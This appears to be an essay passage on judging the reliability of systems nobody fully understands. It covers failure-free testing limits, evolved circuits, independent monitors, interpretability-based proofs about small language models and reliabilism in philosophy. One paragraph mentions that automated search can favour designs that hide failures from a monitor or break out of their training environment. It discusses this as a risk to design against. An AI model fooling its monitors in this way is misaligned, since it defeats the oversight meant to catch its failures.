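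The result is also an upper limit, not a best estimate. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, warn that using such limits out of caution can lead to worse decisions later. A hospital might reject the new operation, whose complication rate has an upper limit of 10 per cent, in favour of an old one with a known rate of 8 per cent, even though the new one is probably safer.

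Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, calculated the chance that a system will keep working. If it has run for *t*₀ hours without failing, and nothing else is known about it, the chance that it will run for another *t* hours is

*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*)

A system that has run for 1,000 hours without a failure has a 99 per cent chance of surviving the next ten hours, a 50 per cent chance of surviving the next 1,000 hours, and about a 10 per cent chance of surviving the next year.

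Critical aircraft systems have a much stricter target, often less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini think this is not unreasonable, since it still means about a 10 per cent chance of at least one catastrophic failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. But someone with no other evidence would have to watch a system run without failure for a billion hours, about 114,000 years, to have even odds that it would last another billion.

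Testing many copies of a system at once is still too slow to confirm a very low failure rate. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. With 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would take 114 years on average.

They also asked whether engineers could fix each bug as it appeared and extrapolate from the improvement. In one experiment, a program failed on fewer than 0.1 per cent of inputs after six bugs were removed. If the trend continued, it would meet the aircraft target after 23 were removed, but finding the last of these would take about 340,000 years. The common bugs appear first, so later ones take longer to find and fixing them achieves less. In data that Littlewood and Strigini cite from some large systems, about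 a third of the faults caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running.

Very slow systems are an exception. If a system receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, Butler and Finelli's calculation gives a test time of only 1.3 years. Flight controls receive at least ten inputs a second, so their testing can't be sped up this way.

Computers have since become much faster, and Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, accept that engineers can now run far more tests in simulation. But they point out that the test equipment, or the program that judges the answers, may be wrong. They also deny having set a fixed limit on how much dependability anyone can demonstrate, because the limit depends on the system and the evidence. For Thompson's circuit, simulated tests would be useless, since no simulation has reproduced its behaviour.

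Other evidence can reduce the amount of testing needed. In the simplest version of Littlewood and Strigini's 1993 formula, such evidence counts as *b* extra hours of running without a failure, and the chance of surviving another *t* hours becomes

(*b* + *t*₀) / (*b* + *t*₀ + *t*)

For a system to have even odds of lasting a million hours after a 1,000-hour test, *b* must be 999,000. Nearly all the confidence must therefore come from sources other than the test. In ordinary engineering, much of it comes from using a well-understood design, which a system with unexplained parts lacks.

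### Ruling out one kind of failure

Understanding a few facts about a system can provide some of that missing confidence. Thompson and Layzell worried about circuits that work normally for a long time and then suddenly change their behaviour, perhaps permanently, without any outside cause. A search that tests each candidate for five seconds can't eliminate these circuits.

The tone circuit has some protection against errors building up over weeks, because every high half-cycle resets the gates in parts A and B to the same fixed state. If a stray pulse puts one of these gates into the wrong state, the next high half-cycle corrects it. Thompson and Layzell concluded that long-term faults were highly unlikely, although they still didn't know how part A measured the length of a pulse.

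The reset also makes short tests more informative. If almost nothing carries over from one cycle to the next, each cycle is nearly an independent trial. One of Thompson's five-second tests contains 27,500 cycles, so a test with no errors would limit the error rate to about 1 in 9,000 cycles. Without the reset, effects could build up over many cycles, and a five-second test might end before they caused an error.

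However, this argument has a gap. The reset restores the gates' logical states, but whatever measures the pulse changes while those states stay the same. If it is an electric charge, a little might remain after each cycle and build up. Something like this probably happened in Garvie and colleagues' word-recognition circuits, whose scores improved with repeated testing. Thompson and Layzell found that the tone circuit responded correctly to single pulses with only 200 nanoseconds of low input on either side. That is good evidence against a large leftover effect from one pulse to the next, but not against one that takes days to appear. The reset also doesn't protect the circuit from heat or ageing.

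### Catching the failures

If engineers can't rule out a failure, they may still be able to catch it. Thompson and Layzell suggested putting a complex circuit inside a simpler system that detects failures and returns the circuit to a safe starting state. Engineers could verify the simple system even if they couldn't explain the circuit. This would have helped with the oscillators that stopped when someone unplugged the soldering iron, because reloading them made them work again. It wouldn't help with a circuit in an overheated room, because the circuit would keep failing until the room cooled.

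Containment works best when checking an answer is easier than producing it. The tone circuit is a poor candidate because the obvious way to check it uses a counter and a clock, which could do the circuit's job themselves. The evolved packing rule c14 is a better one. Its choices are hard to follow, but a program can use one subtraction to check whether an item fits the chosen bin, and use BestFit if it doesn't. This check would prevent the rule from overfilling a bin, but not from packing wastefully.

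Containment can also make testing manageable. Suppose a circuit fails on 1 in 10,000 uses, and its monitor misses 1 in 10,000 failures. If the two are independent, an undetected failure occurs once in 100 million uses. Showing this directly would take 300 million trials with no undetected failure. Engineers could instead test the circuit on 30,000 uses and the monitor on 30,000 deliberately created failures. Littlewood and Strigini recommend making such monitors as independent of the main system as possible. They also cite British nuclear guidelines under which safety-critical software is never assumed to fail less often than once in 10,000 demands, so separate safety mechanisms have to provide the rest of the protection.

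It is a large assumption that different versions of a program fail independently. In Butler and Finelli's example, three versions vote on an answer every second, and each version fails on one input in a million. The chance that the system fails within an hour is about 1 in 100 million if the versions fail independently, but could be as high as 1 in 100 if they don't. When Knight and Leveson tested 27 separately written versions of a program on a million inputs, the versions failed together much more often than independence would predict. According to Littlewood and Strigini, one reason is that some inputs are difficult for every version.

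A simple monitor that works on a different principle probably shares fewer weaknesses with the main system than another version of the same program would. But tests can't confirm that shared failures are extremely rare. In another of Butler and Finelli's examples, two versions fail together once in ten million hours, so engineers could test the system for a century and probably not see a shared failure.

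An automated search might also produce designs that fool the monitor. Dharna and colleagues describe systems that broke the limits of their training environments in ways their developers had thought impossible. If a design can score better by hiding its failures from the monitor, the search may favour it. The monitor is therefore safer if the search can't alter it and if fooling it doesn't improve a design's score.

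### Unexplained steps in a proof

A strange step in a mathematical proof is much less worrying than a strange part in a circuit. Take the claim that *n*⁴ + 4 is never a prime number when *n* is a whole number greater than 1:

1. Add 4*n*² and take it away again: *n*⁴ + 4 = (*n*⁴ + 4*n*² + 4) − 4*n*²
2. Rewrite this as a difference of two squares: (*n*² + 2)² − (2*n*)²
3. Factor it: (*n*² + 2*n* + 2)(*n*² − 2*n* + 2)

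Both factors are greater than 1, so the number isn't prime. The first step looks pointless, and a reader may have no idea how anyone thought of it, but the proof fails without it. The reader can still check that the step is valid, and a valid step can't make the result false. A proof-checking program checks every step of a much longer proof in the same way, accepting a bizarre step only if the rules of logic allow it. A valid step also can't fail because the temperature rises, as a part of a circuit can.

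A proof about a machine is less secure because, as Littlewood and Strigini point out, it applies to a formal description of the machine and its surroundings, which may leave out something important. A proof based on the logic diagram of Thompson's circuit would miss the physical effect that measures the pulses. Better tools can reduce mistakes within proofs, but they can't fix an incomplete description. In 2011, Littlewood and Strigini complained that nobody was collecting figures on how often a "proved" property turned out to be false.

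A neural network is easier to describe completely, because its program and weights determine its output. The difficulty is the number of possible inputs. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) studied how understanding a network can shorten a proof about it. They trained 151 tiny language models to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. The models' average accuracy was 99.92 per cent.

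The researchers worked out the method the models had learned. A single attention head gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as a number smaller by one, so the largest usually gets the most. The head then copies the number it attends to.

They used this explanation to prove minimum levels of accuracy over all possible inputs. The table shows averages for four kinds of proof:

| Basis of the proof | Guaranteed accuracy | Approximate number of calculations |
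|---|---|---|
| Trying every input | 99.92% | 140 trillion |
| Some of the explanation | 95.3% | 34 million |
| More of the explanation | 70.2% | 2 million |
| The same, without one refinement | 34.9% | 2 million |

Trying all 16.8 million possible inputs gives the model's exact accuracy and requires no understanding of how it works, but each additional number in the sequence would multiply the number of inputs by 64. The second proof is much shorter because it checks only sequences with at most three different numbers. It can be proved from the way attention combines its inputs that the model gets a more complicated sequence right if it gets the relevant simple ones right.

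The shorter proofs give weaker guarantees because the explanation doesn't match the network perfectly. A proof has to cover whatever the explanation leaves out, so it assumes that those parts behave in the most harmful way possible. Gross and colleagues compare this to an ablation that replaces the unexplained parts with the worst values they could have. The last two rows of the table show that a better description can double the guaranteed accuracy with about the same amount of computation. The improvement comes from using the fact that some parts of the calculation depend mainly on one of the numbers.

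Several small unexplained effects can together ruin a guarantee. Suppose the explained parts give the right answer a lead of 5 points over the next best, and each unexplained part can change that lead by up to 2 points. One such part can't change the answer, but three could reduce the lead by 6 points, so the right answer is no longer guaranteed, even if their effects normally cancel out. Gross and colleagues had this problem when they approximated four tables of weights in the attention head. Each approximation was close, but the worst possible combination of the errors was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, so the resulting guarantee was useless. They suspect that there is often no short explanation for why such errors cancel out.

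A strong guarantee about a network with unexplained parts may require a proof too long to complete, while a shorter proof may guarantee very little. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends using this tradeoff to test explanations, since a better explanation should produce a shorter proof or a stronger guarantee.

The method is still far from covering a large language model. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) reports that researchers have extended it to networks that do modular addition (like adding hours on a clock) and related operations. But people wrote those proofs by hand, which is the main obstacle to using the method on larger models. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, automate a different task: searching for a small circuit within a network that provably agrees with the whole network over a continuous range of inputs, not just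 on the examples tested. This could show that the parts outside the circuit don't matter within that range, though someone would still have to work out what the parts inside it do.

### Can reliability replace understanding?

Philosophers disagree about whether anyone is justified in believing a computer's results without knowing how it reached them. Paul Humphreys calls a process epistemically opaque to a person who doesn't know all the steps that matter to its justification. Nobody can check every step of a large computer simulation, which seems to imply that nobody is justified in believing its results.

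Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for Trust*, reject that conclusion. On their view, computational reliabilism, a person is justified in believing a result if it comes from a reliable simulation, meaning one that tends to produce true results. They adapted this from the philosopher Alvin Goldman, who gave the example of an espresso machine. A customer who gets a good cup from a reliable machine has reason to expect another tomorrow, even without knowing how the machine works, while a good cup from a bad machine may just be luck.

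Durán and Formanek list four sources of evidence for reliability:

- checks that the program solves its equations correctly and that its results match the world;
- agreement between different models of the same thing;
- a history of successes and failures;
- expert knowledge.

Similar evidence exists for Thompson's circuit, although it isn't a simulation. The circuit worked well in tests over a range of ten degrees, and two experts had a good argument against one kind of long-term fault. By this standard, someone could reasonably believe its output in the Sussex laboratory without knowing how part A works, but would have much less reason to believe it on another chip.

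Julian Newman argued that opacity is a symptom of poor software engineering, since well-organised programs let people find and correct errors. Durán and Formanek reply that good engineers also hide details on purpose, so that a programmer can use one part of a system without knowing all of its inner workings. Newman's remedy would also be hard to apply to an evolved circuit, because nobody organised it.

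Another objection is that the evidence for reliability may itself be unreliable, as when a test depends on a faulty random number generator. Goldman's theory doesn't require people to justify the methods they rely on. Durán and Formanek do require reasons for trusting each method, but then what justifies those reasons? They admit that they can't say where this chain of justification ends. Engineers face the same problem when they wonder whether their test equipment works.

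Durán (2025) argues in *Beyond transparency* that a good test score isn't enough either. The example is a neural network that Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained in 2016 to sort photographs of faces into "criminal" and "non-criminal", which got about 95 per cent right. Durán holds that this didn't justify believing that someone was a criminal because of their face, and that knowing which facial features the network used wouldn't justify it either. For Durán, a reliable algorithm also needs sound scientific methods and scrutiny by people who understand the subject. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks reliabilism means trusting whatever scores well, but it makes reliability harder to establish. The strongest reason to reject the classifier comes from what people know about faces and crime, so some understanding of the subject is still necessary, even if understanding the network isn't.

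Schmidt and Blatt (2026), in *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*, accept much of the theory but argue that reliability also depends on the user. They give the example of a rescue robot that labels an object "door, 100%". An inexperienced police officer may take this as certain, while the robot's developer knows the label can be wrong. The same output can lead to a reliable belief in one person and an unreliable one in another. Durán has since written that the process includes the setting in which people design and use an algorithm, but Schmidt and Blatt object that he doesn't work out what follows from this.

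Schmidt and Blatt also criticise the theory for not specifying how reliable a system has to be. Being right more often than wrong is clearly not enough when identifying a bomb, and they argue that the standard should rise with the harm an error could cause. Most users can't judge the evidence of reliability themselves, so they would have to rely on independent certifiers. Schmidt and Blatt accept that an opaque system may sometimes be good enough when an explanation would be too hard to obtain, but think that some sensitive uses may require one on moral grounds. They also cite Alvarado, who argues that outside evidence can't completely replace knowledge of how a system works, and Pawlowski and Barman, who warn that deliberate attacks can undermine the usual evidence of reliability.

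If reliabilism requires more reliability when the stakes are higher, a system may be reliable enough to deserve trust before testing can give anyone enough evidence to trust it. A few thousand trials without an error may be enough for a program that sorts holiday photographs. For flight controls, Littlewood and Strigini argued in 1993 that even if engineers achieved the required reliability, they wouldn't know it until the system had been in use for a very long time.
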